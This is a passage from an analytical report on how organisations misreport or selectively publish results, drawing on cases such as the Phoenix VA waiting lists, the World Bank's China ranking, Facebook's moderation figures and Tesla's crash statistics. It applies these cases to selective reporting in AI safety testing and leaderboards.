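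The 24% figure may include legitimate requests, because a researcher may have a good reason to remove a record, such as a faulty instrument, and the survey left it to the statistician to judge the motive. Berezow, writing for the advocacy group American Council on Science and Health, therefore goes too far in calling the figure unequivocal evidence of requests for fraud. Shuster and Delcher, who reanalysed the data, consider the reliance on statisticians' judgement of motive a more serious weakness than faulty memory in *A Wake-Up Call to Statistical Consultants* (2019). Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell malice from poor knowledge of statistics.

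The response rate also falls from 74.7% to 49% if the whole sample is counted. Wang and colleagues reported usable answers from 390 of the 522 people contacted, but Shuster and Delcher count 800 people in the sample. Statisticians who had received inappropriate requests may have been more likely to answer. If none of the other 410 had received one, the share asked to remove or alter records would fall from 24% to about 12%, and the share asked to under-report from 55% to about 27%. Shuster and Delcher made the same cautious assumption for the three requests they considered most serious. They still estimated, with 95% confidence, that more than 1,800 of the American Statistical Association's 17,400 members had received at least one of these in five years.

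These are counts of requests, and the survey didn't ask statisticians whether they complied, so the counts don't show whether any published results were distorted. The requests came from clients or colleagues, who may have had less power over the statisticians than an employer has over its staff. Younger statisticians reported the worst requests most often. This may be because researchers put more pressure on people with less standing, or because younger staff do more of the hands-on analysis or apply stricter standards.

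A more recent survey found pressure to be less common, although it asked a different question. *Interpretation of statistical findings in randomised trials* (Hemming, Kudrna and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 101 statisticians who work on clinical trials in the UK, Australia and Canada. Asked about pressure to put a "positive spin" on findings, 10% said it was frequent, 34% occasional and 56% rare. There was no option for "never", so the 56% may include people who had met no pressure. The invitations went from one manager to the next, so it is hard to know how many people received one and did not answer.

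The written comments in this survey describe pressure within a team. One respondent wrote, "Often you are the only statistician in a room of excitable clinicians", and added that it could be hard to hold one's ground. In the closed questions, 29% said the principal investigator, who leads the trial, usually drove the interpretation of its findings, while 9% said the statistician did. Most described interpretation as a joint effort. Some respondents said journal editors or reviewers had made the team tone down its claims, though others complained that journals insisted on a simple yes or no.

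People may be more candid about pressure from others than about their own conduct. Daniele Fanelli's meta-analysis of surveys, *How many scientists fabricate and falsify research?* (2009), found that about 2% of scientists admitted fabricating, falsifying or altering data at least once, while about 14% said they knew of a colleague who had. The first figure is probably too low, because some people will not admit misconduct even anonymously. The second is harder to interpret, because several people may have the same colleague in mind. Surveys that ask statisticians about inappropriate requests have the same problem, because one researcher can approach many statisticians.

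### From these studies to AI laboratories

In both the word game and safety testing, people mark their own work against a threshold and know which result is welcome. But lies are easier to catch in safety testing, because AI testers usually work in teams and keep computer records of the model's answers, so a colleague can often recount the failures. This makes it risky to report a false number, but it does much less to deter a tester from leaving out a test or grading a borderline answer generously, because either choice may be defensible. If the statisticians' experience is a guide, AI companies will have more trouble with selective reporting than with falsification.

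The effects are unlikely to be the same size in AI testing. The students could gain at most $14 and believed they were anonymous, whereas delaying a model can cost a company far more, and a tester who misreports a result can lose their career. Higher stakes increase both the temptation to misreport and the penalty for it, and it is hard to say which effect would be larger. The 30% rate of false claims among the students is therefore not an estimate of the rate among AI testers.

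These studies also provide little evidence about whether people act on what they think leaders want without being asked. In the word game the researchers stated the goal aloud, and the American survey concerned requests that somebody had made. An AI company could test for anticipation by giving experienced testers the same set of model answers, telling a random half of them that the leadership hopes to launch the model this month, and comparing how the two halves grade the borderline answers and which results they choose to report. The company could then use an anonymous staff survey to look for the same behaviour in real work. It would be better to ask staff about specific events, such as a test that someone dropped after seeing the score, and what happened next, than about "pressure" in general.

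## Government cases established by inquiries and audits

Inspectors, auditors and lawyers can sometimes obtain the emails, drafts and raw data behind a government figure. They examine real decisions with careers and budgets at stake, which the experiments could only imitate. None of the cases below concerns AI, but in each one a published measure mattered to someone with power over the people who produced it.

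### English ambulances and the eight-minute mark

From 1996, England's public ambulance trusts had a target of reaching 75% of immediately life-threatening (Category A) emergency calls within eight minutes. In 1999–2000 some trusts managed only 40%. In 2002–03 the government made the target a key part of each trust's published "star rating", and managers of badly rated trusts risked public shaming and dismissal. By the end of that year even the worst trust reported nearly 70%.

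Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, asked how much of this improvement was real. The health inspectorate had found evidence that a third of the trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. In uncorrected figures, the number of responses declined unevenly but steadily as the times got longer. Corrected figures had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly implied that someone had changed times of between eight and nine minutes to meet the eight-minute limit.

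This pile-up is called bunching. Suppose a trust records 90 responses in the seventh minute, 110 in the eighth, 40 in the ninth and 60 in the tenth. A steady decline would have put about 80 in the eighth minute and 70 in the ninth, so about 30 responses seem to have moved from the ninth minute to the eighth. If the trust had 1,000 calls, those 30 would raise its score by three percentage points, enough to turn a failing 73% into a passing 76%. The students in the word game who found eight words but claimed nine would have produced the same pattern.

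Bunching suggests manipulation but does not prove it, because honest effort can also cause it. An ambulance crew that knows it is about to miss the target may drive faster. Researchers found a milder peak just at the four-hour target in hospital emergency departments, where staff can create one by hurrying to deal with patients before the limit. An auditor needs a second record, such as the vehicle's location, to tell a fast ambulance from an altered time. The auditor also needs the individual times, because the published percentage does not show the spike. The same check could work in AI testing if graders score each answer for harmfulness and count only answers above a cut-off as failures. An excess of answers just below the cut-off would be suspicious.

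The definitions also left room for interpretation. Trusts classed anywhere from under 10% to over 50% of emergency calls as Category A. This range shows that they were not measuring the same thing, though it does not prove that any of them reclassified calls to meet the target. The rules also did not make clear when the clock started, so a trust could report shorter response times by starting it later, without altering any recorded time. In some places, patients in urgent need waited behind less serious cases classed as Category A.

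Bevan and Hood describe strong incentives but report no order from ministers to change the times. They also found no systematic audit of the figures, although much of the data came from the organisations being rated. The government could therefore announce success without learning how much of it was false.

The size of the real improvement is still disputed. In *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (Bevan, 2009), one of the two critics defended the targets, arguing that they had led to real improvements in care. The other UK countries did not adopt star ratings, so they offer a comparison. According to official figures, by March 2003 almost nobody in England was waiting more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

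Patient surveys suggest that the official figures for emergency departments exaggerated a real gain. The official share of patients who spent less than four hours there rose from 77% in 2002 to 96% in 2004–05, but in patient surveys it rose from 69% to 77% over roughly the same period. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but if their errors stayed constant, less than half of the official gain was real. Some gains also harmed patients in ways that the targets did not measure. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

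### Unofficial waiting lists in Phoenix

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals for military veterans. It aimed to give patients an appointment within 14 days of the date they asked for, and waiting times counted towards managers' performance appraisals. At the hospital in Phoenix, Arizona, staff made the waits look short by keeping patients out of the official count.

The department's inspector general reported the first findings in VA OIG's *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014). About 1,700 veterans were waiting for a primary care appointment without being on the official electronic list. Some existed only on paper printouts. The inspectors also took a sample of 226 patients and worked out how long each had really waited for a first appointment:

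| | Hospital's figures | Inspectors' figures |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 24 days | 115 days |
| Patients who waited more than 14 days | 43% | 84% |

Schedulers could also hide the wait of a patient who was already in the queue. They looked up the next free appointment, asked the patient whether it would do, and then entered its date as the one the patient had wanted. The computer counted the days between the wanted date and the appointment date, so it recorded a wait of zero days.

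The hospital's director, Sharon Helman, had made access to primary care her "Wildly Important Goal". The inspectors found that the hospital's leaders had greatly understated waiting times in their own appraisals, which helped to determine awards and pay rises. The final report, VA OIG's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014), described Helman's claimed improvements as inaccurate or unsupported. Helman denied ordering a secret list. The department dismissed her that November, and the judge who heard her appeal upheld the dismissal because she had accepted improper gifts, but did not find that she had manipulated the waiting times. It is therefore much better established that the figures were false than that she had a part in falsifying them.

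A second dispute was over whether the delays had caused deaths, since early allegations had linked the secret lists to as many as forty. The inspectors found that delays had harmed patients, but Constantine Cannon's *The Final Phoenix VA Report Is Out* notes that they found no conclusive evidence that the delays had caused deaths. The statement about the lack of conclusive evidence was missing from an earlier draft that the department had reviewed, and members of Congress asked whether officials had requested the addition. The acting inspector general, Richard Griffin, denied that officials had dictated his conclusions. Inspectors' reports are also results that powerful people may want to influence.

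Other hospitals besides Phoenix also had false waiting times. According to IAVA (2014), a veterans' organisation, the inspector general was already investigating 42 facilities when the first report appeared. The department's own audit that June found that 13% of the scheduling staff it interviewed had been told to enter a date other than the one the patient had asked for. It also concluded that the hospitals could not have met the 14-day goal with the staff they had. Leaders who set an impossible target and reward people for meeting it can get false figures from many offices without telling anyone to lie.

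### China's rank in *Doing Business*

The World Bank's annual report *Doing Business* ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. In 2017 the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, were seeking more capital from member governments, including China. Senior Chinese officials were complaining that China's rank of 78 did not reflect its reforms.

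The Bank later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate what followed. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs the events from emails, interviews and building access records. On 16 October 2017, a leader of the *Doing Business* team approved a final report that ranked China 85th. The next day, Kim's aides asked how China would rank if the team added Hong Kong's data to China's. It would have ranked 70th. Georgieva rejected this on 18 October for political reasons. She asked the team to try using only the better score of Beijing and Shanghai instead of averaging the two, but that would also have raised the scores of competing countries.

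On 19 October the senior director responsible for the report recommended publishing the actual numbers with an explanation. Later that day, according to the investigators, Georgieva asked her adviser Simeon Djankov, one of the founders of the index, to guide the report to publication. A small group then searched for entries about China that they could reasonably question and change without affecting other countries' scores. They changed three, on starting a business, legal rights in lending, and paying taxes. China's score rose by nearly a point and its rank returned to 78.

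At least one of the changes was defensible, because experts disagreed about the effect of a Chinese law on secured loans. The fault was that the group started with the rank it wanted and looked only for changes that would help China. In an honest check, it would also have looked for points that the team had awarded too generously, and for similar doubts about other countries. A reader of the published tables could hardly have spotted the problem.

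Staff in this case anticipated what leaders wanted and also faced more direct pressure. The investigators found no proof that Kim had ordered improper changes. He told them that his staff might have mistaken his wish to know China's rank for an instruction to improve it, and the investigators thought it likely that his aides had pursued the result they believed he wanted. Lower-ranking employees heard that the request came from the top of the Bank and felt they could not refuse without risking their jobs.

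Georgieva immediately denied the allegations, writing in *Statement by IMF Managing Director Kristalina Georgieva* (2021) that she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her role. According to BNN Bloomberg (2021), she said she had only asked the team to check the data thoroughly. Gulf Times reported that she took credit for blocking the Hong Kong proposal and accused Kim's office of manipulation. Djankov told the investigators that he had played no part in revising the report and did not remember an email in which he praised the changes and approved publication. The investigators did not believe him, partly because building records showed he was in Washington when he said he had mostly been in London.

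The senior director, Shanta Devarajan, also disputed the investigators' account. He had told them that his colleagues made "judgment calls" to push the data in a certain direction for geopolitical reasons. After the report came out, he said in a statement carried by Rappler that he had never felt pressure to change China's scores and that the lawyers had used only half of what he told them. Both statements could be true if he saw the changes as a reasonable favour to the institution.

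Georgieva had by then become head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), whose board questioned both her and the lawyers. *IMF backs Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated* (Kurtenbach, 2021) reports that in October 2021 the board decided the evidence "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had played an improper role, and expressed full confidence in her. The decision did not affect the finding that staff had improperly altered China's data, which the Bank's own review had already established. The board wanted conclusive proof before acting against Georgieva, while the lawyers had judged which of several conflicting accounts was the most credible.

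Djankov had meanwhile joined the Bank's staff and taken charge of the department that produced the index. The investigators found that, for the 2020 edition, he had the team raise Saudi Arabia above Jordan on a list of the most improved countries and disregard three reforms in Azerbaijan. He said the Azerbaijan decision was correct because he distrusted that country's government. The investigators accepted that some of his changes were plausible and broke only unwritten rules, which made it harder for employees to object. The team took its concerns to management only after he had left. The World Bank dates the first internal reports of problems to June 2020, more than two years after it published the altered rank for China. It abandoned the index in 2021.

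### Measures of the war in Afghanistan

The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), which Congress set up to monitor spending there, depended on the US-led military command for figures on Afghan forces and territory. The command could replace, classify or stop producing its measures, so nobody needed to change the numbers themselves.

The command used three successive systems for rating Afghan army and police units. The top grade once meant that a unit could operate independently, but from 2011 it meant "independent with advisors". The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, told lawmakers in 2012 that this change was partly why more units were reaching the top grade.

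In 2014 the ratings became less detailed, and that autumn the command classified even their summary. The Center for Public Integrity's *NATO suddenly classifies ratings of Afghan military and police capabilities* (2014) reports that the command had begun to grade whole brigades instead of the units within them. John Sopko, who headed SIGAR, called the classification "inexplicable". It hid good results as well as bad ones, since most of the army brigades under review met the standard in five of six categories, while the police had growing weaknesses.

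The military said it needed to protect information about how ready Afghan forces were to fight. In early 2015 it partly reversed a wider classification but kept the readiness data secret, according to FAS's *Govt Backtracks on Classifying Afghanistan Data* (2015). Secrecy is easier to justify for a list of weak units, which an enemy could use, than for national totals. When the military classified more data in 2017, SIGAR's staff concluded that none of it could endanger the mission. BuzzFeed News' *How To Deal With Bad News From Afghanistan* reports that civilian deaths in air strikes were also left out, and that the military said the Afghan government wanted this. The Afghan defence ministry said it had never made such a request.

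The strongest case for suspicion is the command's decision to stop assessing who controlled each Afghan district. SIGAR had published these assessments since 2015. By July 2018 the government controlled or influenced 226 of 407 districts, or 55.5%, down 16 percentage points and the lowest share since the count began, according to CounterVortex's *Afghan government control lowest yet*. The command made its last assessment that October. It told SIGAR that the assessments were "of limited decision-making value" to the commander and cited uncertainty in the models behind them.

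Both reasons may have been sincere. A commander can reasonably stop collecting data he doesn't use, and a joint report by several inspectors general (USAID OIG, 2019) also described the assessments as imperfect. But the same report counted them among the few measures of progress available, and the command discontinued a tracker of Afghan security reforms in the same quarter. SIGAR knew of no other unclassified figure from the command that consistently tracked the security situation, so Congress and the public lost much more than the commander did.

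Sopko inferred a motive from the sequence of events. In Military Times' *We will do this again* (2021), he accused the military of changing its standards to make success easier to show and, when that no longer worked, of classifying the assessment tool. The Taliban took Kabul a few weeks later, which showed that official confidence in the Afghan forces had been badly misplaced, but not why officers had dropped a particular measure. The public documents record what the command withdrew, when, and the reasons it gave, but they contain no order to hide bad results.

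### A dismissal at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it reduced its earlier figures for May and June by a combined 258,000. President Donald Trump dismissed the bureau's head, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and claimed without evidence that the figures had been "rigged" to make him look bad. His economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the president wanted his own people there to make the numbers more transparent and reliable. The bureau revises its figures every month as late replies arrive from employers. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same post in his first term, said the head does not see the numbers until staff have finished them.

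Trump chose E. J. Antoni, a critic of the bureau from the conservative Heritage Foundation, to replace McEntarfer, but withdrew the nomination at the end of September. In January 2026 he named Brett Matsumoto, an economist from the bureau. In the meantime the bureau published another unwelcome correction, a preliminary estimate that it had overcounted jobs in March 2025 by 911,000. This is only weak evidence that its staff were resisting pressure, because most of the overcount arose under the previous president and the White House used the estimate to justify McEntarfer's dismissal.

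None of this is evidence that anyone altered the data, before or after McEntarfer left. But the dismissal showed every official who produces economic figures that they can lose their job over an unwelcome one. Staff who want to avoid that could make small choices in the government's favour, for example when estimating missing replies. Rules that separate statisticians from politicians limit the opportunity for this, and government bodies that test AI models may need similar protection.

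### Which cases come to light

Inquiries can establish intent because they have access to records and staff that ordinary researchers lack. WilmerHale collected about five million documents and reviewed 80,000 of them. In Phoenix, inspectors interviewed 237 current and former employees and searched about 1,035,000 emails, according to VA OIG (2017). They also read nine managers' performance appraisals to see what those managers had claimed. The most useful document is often a record of the result before anyone intervened. Without the draft that placed China at 85, investigators would have had only the published rank of 78 and some defensible judgements. For an AI model, the equivalent would be the first complete table of test results, produced before anyone decided what to publish.

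Even this access had gaps, because the World Bank erased employees' phones when they left or upgraded, so messages about the rankings may have disappeared. WilmerHale, which the Bank itself had hired, was not asked to check whether the data were accurate. Bretton Woods Project's *Death of Doing Business report greatly exaggerated* (2021) notes that a second report, on staff conduct, was due to go to the Bank's human resources department and not to its board.

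The larger problem is that an inquiry may never begin unless someone complains. Phoenix became a scandal because a retired doctor complained, and the World Bank's staff spoke up only after a feared manager had gone. Employees who are content or very frightened may never complain. A collection of famous cases therefore probably includes too many explicit requests and altered records, and too few cases in which staff quietly guessed what their leaders wanted. It also cannot be used to estimate how common manipulation is, because nobody counts the offices where it did not happen.

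Auditors can better estimate how common deliberate misreporting is by checking organisations that nobody has accused. In 2002 England's Audit Commission spot-checked waiting-time data at 41 hospital trusts. Bevan and Hood report that it found errors in at least one indicator at 19 trusts, but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three. Treating every trust with errors as manipulating its data would have overstated the problem more than sixfold. If the 41 trusts were a random sample, the true share of trusts with detectable deliberate misreporting was probably between 2% and 20%.

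## Company cases established by internal documents and reanalysis

Companies rarely face inquiries like those in Phoenix or at the World Bank. Outsiders mostly check a company's safety figures using documents that employees leak or data that researchers obtain and reanalyse. Such checks have found problems with what Facebook reported about the AI it uses to find posts that break its rules, and with what Tesla reported about the AI it uses to drive cars.

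### Facebook's two figures for hate speech

Facebook (now Meta) often publicly judged its moderation by its "proactive rate", the share of the hate speech it removed that its automated systems had found before any user reported it. Ranking Digital Rights (2021), a group that assesses technology companies, puts the 2020 rate at 95%. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg cited 94% to Congress that year. But the company's own researchers estimated that it removed less than 5% of all hate speech on the platform, according to documents leaked by former product manager Frances Haugen and reported by The Washington Post (2021).

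Both figures can be true. Suppose users post 10,000 pieces of hate speech and Facebook removes 400, of which its systems found 380 and users reported 20. The proactive rate is 380 out of 400, or 95%, but Facebook has removed only 4% of the hate speech. If Facebook stopped acting on users' reports, the proactive rate would rise to 100% while the share removed fell to 3.8%.

Neither percentage measures how much hate speech people see, because the number of people who see a post before Facebook removes it varies widely. Gizmodo describes the internal estimate in terms of views, with automated systems removing posts that generated 3–5% of the views of hate speech. Press accounts often failed to distinguish a share of views from a share of posts. The corresponding estimate for content that broke the violence and incitement rules was 0.6%.

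Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of this work, argued that exposure mattered more than removals. According to NZ Herald, Facebook said that hate speech made up 0.05% of what users viewed, half the level of three quarters earlier. This figure, which Facebook had published since late 2020, is a better measure of exposure than the proactive rate. It can also fall without any removals, because Facebook can show a post to fewer people. But it is an average, so it doesn't show how exposure varies between users. If 1% of users saw all the hate speech, it would make up 5% of what they viewed.

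Facebook's leaders had an obvious reason to prefer the 94% figure to the 5% figure. Zuckerberg's use of the higher figure is not evidence that he or anyone else chose the measure to conceal the lower one.

### The report that Facebook shelved

The evidence of motive is better for a report on Facebook's most viewed content. In August 2021 the company published what it presented as its first such report, covering April to June. The most popular posts were mostly harmless, such as recipes and cute animals, and Rosen said Facebook had worked to become "by far the most transparent platform on the internet".

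Two days later the New York Times revealed that Facebook had prepared a report for January to March and withheld it. The most viewed link in those months was a news story suggesting that a COVID-19 vaccine might have been involved in a doctor's death. Qatar Tribune's *Facebook fearing public outcry shelved earlier report on popular posts*, a reprint of the Times story, cites internal emails in which executives worried that the report would make the company look bad.

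Facebook released the earlier report the next day. Michigan Public (2021) quotes Facebook spokesperson Andy Stone as saying the company had held it back because of "key fixes to the system we wanted to make". In a longer statement carried by Madhyamam's *Fb shelved its report on 'most viewed posts'*, Stone added that Facebook "knew the attention it would garner", which partly confirmed what the emails showed. The fixes may have been real, but they did not stop Facebook from publishing the report once the press knew about it.

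Here the leaders themselves reported selectively, so nobody had to guess what they wanted. As in Ronald Dye's theory, silence worked because readers did not know there was anything to disclose. The decision to start the series may also have been defensive. CJR's *Facebook “transparency report” turns out to be anything but* (2021) describes the series as an apparent response to Kevin Roose, a Times columnist who had been tracking popular posts on the site.

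The withheld report was more embarrassing than incriminating. The story about the doctor came from the South Florida Sun Sentinel, an established newspaper, and its popularity does not measure how much false information Facebook users were seeing.

### The regulator's 40% for Tesla

Tesla's Autopilot can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver must watch the road. After a driver using it died in Florida in May 2016, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation. In January 2017 it reported that the rate of crashes in which an airbag deployed had fallen by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer, the steering component. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, promoted this figure on Twitter. The agency did not publish the number of crashes or the miles driven that it used to calculate it.

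Quality Control Systems, a small data-analysis company, asked for the data and then sued. NHTSA argued that disclosure would likely cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm", but released the data in November 2018, 641 days after the request. The company published its reanalysis in *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019).

The agency counted 86 crashes in 64.8 million miles before installation and 192 crashes in 235.9 million miles afterwards. The rate fell 39%, from 1.33 to 0.81 crashes per million miles. But for more than half of the 43,781 cars, Tesla's data did not include the exact mileage at installation, and the agency counted many of the missing miles as zero. Of the 86 earlier crashes, 18 involved cars for which the agency had counted no earlier miles. Leaving out those 18 crashes would shrink the fall to 22%.

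Another 8,881 cars had a mileage reading before Autosteer was installed and a higher one after, and the agency ignored the miles in between. The ignored miles totaled 2.6 times the miles it counted before installation. The crash rate in this group rose by about 60% after installation if the cars drove all the ignored miles before it, but fell by more than three-quarters if they drove them all afterwards.

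Only 5,714 cars had complete data. They had 32 airbag crashes in 42.0 million miles before Autosteer was installed and 64 in 52.8 million miles afterwards, so their crash rate rose by 59%. With so few crashes, a simple 95% confidence interval for the rise runs from about 4% to 140%. Tesla objected that Quality Control Systems Corp. had set aside most of the cars. That is a good reason not to conclude that Autosteer caused crashes, and Quality Control Systems Corp. did not vouch for the data either. It also found, oddly, that cars that had driven further were less likely to have crashed. But Tesla's objection does not make the 40% figure valid, because that figure depended on the missing miles.

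NHTSA told reporters that it was reviewing the reanalysis "with interest", according to Autocar Pro's *Tesla safety rating labelled 'implausible' in new report*. The agency had already begun calling its own calculation "cursory" in 2018. The records show that the agency mishandled missing data, but not that anyone asked it for a favourable result.

### How road type changes Tesla's figures

Tesla began publishing its quarterly crash rates in 2018. From July 2018 to March 2021, cars using Autopilot had on average 43% fewer crashes per mile than Teslas driven by hand with safety features such as automatic emergency braking. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) examines how much of this gap came from where people used Autopilot. About 93% of Autopilot miles were on freeways, compared with 30% of miles driven by hand, and drivers in a large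 US study crashed about twice as often per mile on other roads as on freeways.

That difference could produce most of the gap even if Autopilot had no effect on safety. If every car had a crash rate of 1 on freeways and 2 elsewhere, cars on Autopilot would average 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 2 = 1.07, and cars driven by hand would average 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 2 = 1.70. Autopilot would then appear to cut crashes by 37%.

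After adjusting Tesla's figures for road type, Goodall found that Autopilot's average advantage shrank from 43% to 10%, and that Autopilot did worse in two of the eleven quarters. The 10% is rough, because the data on where people used Autopilot came from only 25 Teslas, many driven around Boston. Few Tesla owners are young, and young drivers crash most, so adjusting for age raised the estimated crash rates by about 11%. That adjustment matters when Tesla compares its cars with everyone else's.

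In early January 2023, Tesla replaced the crash rates in all its past reports and merged its two categories of driving without Autopilot, one with active safety features and one without them. It said it had found double-counted crashes, crashes in which no airbag or other restraint had deployed, and faulty mileage records. Goodall (2023), in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*, recovered the old figures from the Internet Archive. Over the same eleven quarters, the merged category averaged 71.3 crashes per 100 million miles, while the two original categories had averaged 48.7 and 69.7. Merging alone could not produce an average higher than both, so Tesla must also have changed the underlying counts.

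The change made Autopilot look better by raising its advantage for those eleven quarters from 43%, against cars with active safety features, to 62%, against the merged category. Yet emergency braking switches itself on at the start of every drive, so most manual driving should have belonged in the safer of the old categories. Goodall considered several explanations, including different definitions and missing data, but could not determine which was right. Tesla's stated corrections may be genuine, but they do not explain this pattern.

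### From "10 times safer" to the current report

Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also works on city streets and still requires an attentive driver. In July 2025 Tesla's finance chief said a car on FSD was "10x safer" and that this would help sales. The board chair repeated the claim in November, at the meeting where shareholders approved a pay package for Musk worth up to $1 trillion.

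Reuters (2026) found that Tesla had counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but had compared them with all US crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, many of them less severe. A former NHTSA statistician redid the comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes for both groups, and the tenfold advantage fell to about threefold. The threefold figure is still not a fair estimate of what the system adds, because the average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle is 12.8, and newer cars of most makes have better safety features.

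Tesla did not respond to detailed questions from Reuters. The federal data Tesla used also included airbag crashes, so a fairer comparison was available. Two US senators took this as a sign that the choice may have been deliberate. The leaders' incentive is clear from how they used the figure, but it is not known who chose the comparison or why.

Four former employees told Reuters that Tesla staff had worked long hours before public demonstrations, mapping the routes and training the software on particular hazards to make it look more capable than it was. Waymo, a competitor, also maps a city before it launches there, so the preparation itself is normal. If the employees are right, it was misleading because Musk claimed that Tesla's system did not need it. This would be like training an AI model on a benchmark's test questions and then presenting its score as a measure of general ability.

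In late 2026 Tesla claims a ninefold advantage. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* gives its latest figures, which cover twelve months in North America:

| | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla using FSD | 6,006,200 |
| Tesla driven by hand, with active safety features | 2,031,221 |
| US average, as estimated by Tesla | 660,164 |

In this table, a Tesla driven by hand already does three times better than the US average, so FSD could account for at most the remaining threefold gap. The gap between hand-driven Teslas and the US average could come from newer cars, different drivers or the mismatch between airbag and tow-away crashes. Tesla was still using the mismatched comparison in May 2026. If it still is, correcting it would raise the US average to roughly 2 million miles, about the same as a Tesla driven by hand.

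Tesla has given European regulators a more careful analysis in *Article 39*, a dashboard supporting its application for approval, which compares FSD with Teslas driven by hand on the same class of road. FSD had 69% fewer major collisions on arterial roads, 50% fewer on urban collector streets and 40% fewer on local streets, so road type does not explain the whole gap in these data. Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for traffic, weather or time of day, and that drivers may choose to use FSD in easier conditions. The figures also measure the system and a supervising human together, so they are weak evidence of how safely it would drive alone.

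The same document reports no collisions due to FSD's performance in 793,000 miles of testing in Europe. But a fleet of manually driven Teslas would have about a 68% chance of covering that distance without a major collision, based on their rate in North America.

Changes from one report to the next are also hard to interpret. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critic's newsletter, calculates that the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. It presents more frequent crashes as a sign of declining safety, but a shift towards city driving would raise the overall crash rate even if the system had not become worse on any road.

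Outsiders cannot settle these questions with federal records. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes, but not the miles their cars drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from its data. In a letter to the agency, Senator Markey's office (2026) says that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts its crash details as confidential business information. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report that in November 2026 redactions still limited what the public could learn from the records.

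### Research that companies allegedly stopped or softened

A company can also avoid an unwelcome statistic by not producing it. In September 2025, current and former Meta employees gave Congress documents about the company's research on children in virtual reality. They alleged that after Haugen's leak, Meta's lawyers had begun to screen, edit and sometimes veto studies on sensitive subjects. Jason Sattizahn, a former researcher, said his manager had told him to delete a recording in which a teenager described adults sexually propositioning his younger brother.

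Meta denied suppressing research. It called the claims a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative", and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual reality division since 2022. It also said privacy law requires companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. That requirement could justify deleting a recording, but not leaving its substance out of a report. The employees' documents are evidence that lawyers were involved in the research, but it is disputed whether the lawyers meant to hide risks to children.

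The evidence about OpenAI is thinner. In December 2025, Wired reported that at least two members of its economic research team had left amid concern that the company had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's harm to the economy. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message to colleagues that the team faced a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocacy arm. OpenAI said the team's work was rigorous and its scope had grown. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects but, as a leading developer of AI, also had to build solutions. Researchers could have taken Kwon's message as a hint about which findings were welcome, or as an ordinary decision about priorities. Wired relied partly on unnamed sources, and there is no public draft to compare with a published version.

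### What leakers leave out

A leaked document can contain the denominator missing from a published statistic, or show what executives knew when they chose to withhold a report, but the leaker chooses which documents to release. According to CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed*, 17 news organisations reviewed redacted versions of Haugen's tens of thousands of pages of documents, and Zuckerberg suggested that the documents were cherry-picked to mislead.

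He had reason to worry about selection, although selection does not make the documents false. Suppose a company carries out 1,000 internal safety studies, reports 980 fairly and hides 20. An employee who leaves in protest will probably copy files about the 20, and journalists will write about the worst of those. Readers would see much the same stories if the company had hidden 500. An internal estimate can also come from one team whose colleagues disagreed with it, and the leaker may not have copied their reply. Quality Control Systems avoided this problem by suing for the data on every car in the regulator's analysis, though the data still came from Tesla.

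Companies' replies can be selective in the same way. Meta's count of approved studies does not show how many proposals its lawyers rejected or how many reports they changed. An investigator would need the full list of proposals and drafts from before and after legal review. Those drafts may become harder to obtain. The employees also alleged that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to protect sensitive work with attorney-client privilege, which can keep documents out of court.

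## Selection in AI leaderboards and model announcements

Outsiders rarely see a company's drafts, but they can watch part of the testing on a public leaderboard. Researchers have estimated how many variants companies tested privately on Arena (known for a time as LMArena), where visitors vote on models' answers, and measured how much a second attempt can raise a score. Others have counted the benchmarks companies choose for their announcements. Most of this evidence concerns what models can do and how much people like their answers, and only some of it applies to safety.

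### How Arena turns votes into ratings

A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A model's share of wins would be a poor basis for a ranking, because some models meet stronger opponents than others. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a method that also produces ratings in sports and online games. It gives every AI model a strength π, where

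probability that A beats B = π(A) / (π(A) + π(B))

and then finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. If A wins two-thirds of its contests against B, and B wins two-thirds of its contests against C, their strengths are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. A should then beat C 80% of the time, even if the two have never met. Arena converts the strengths to a scale similar to chess ratings, on which a model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of their contests.

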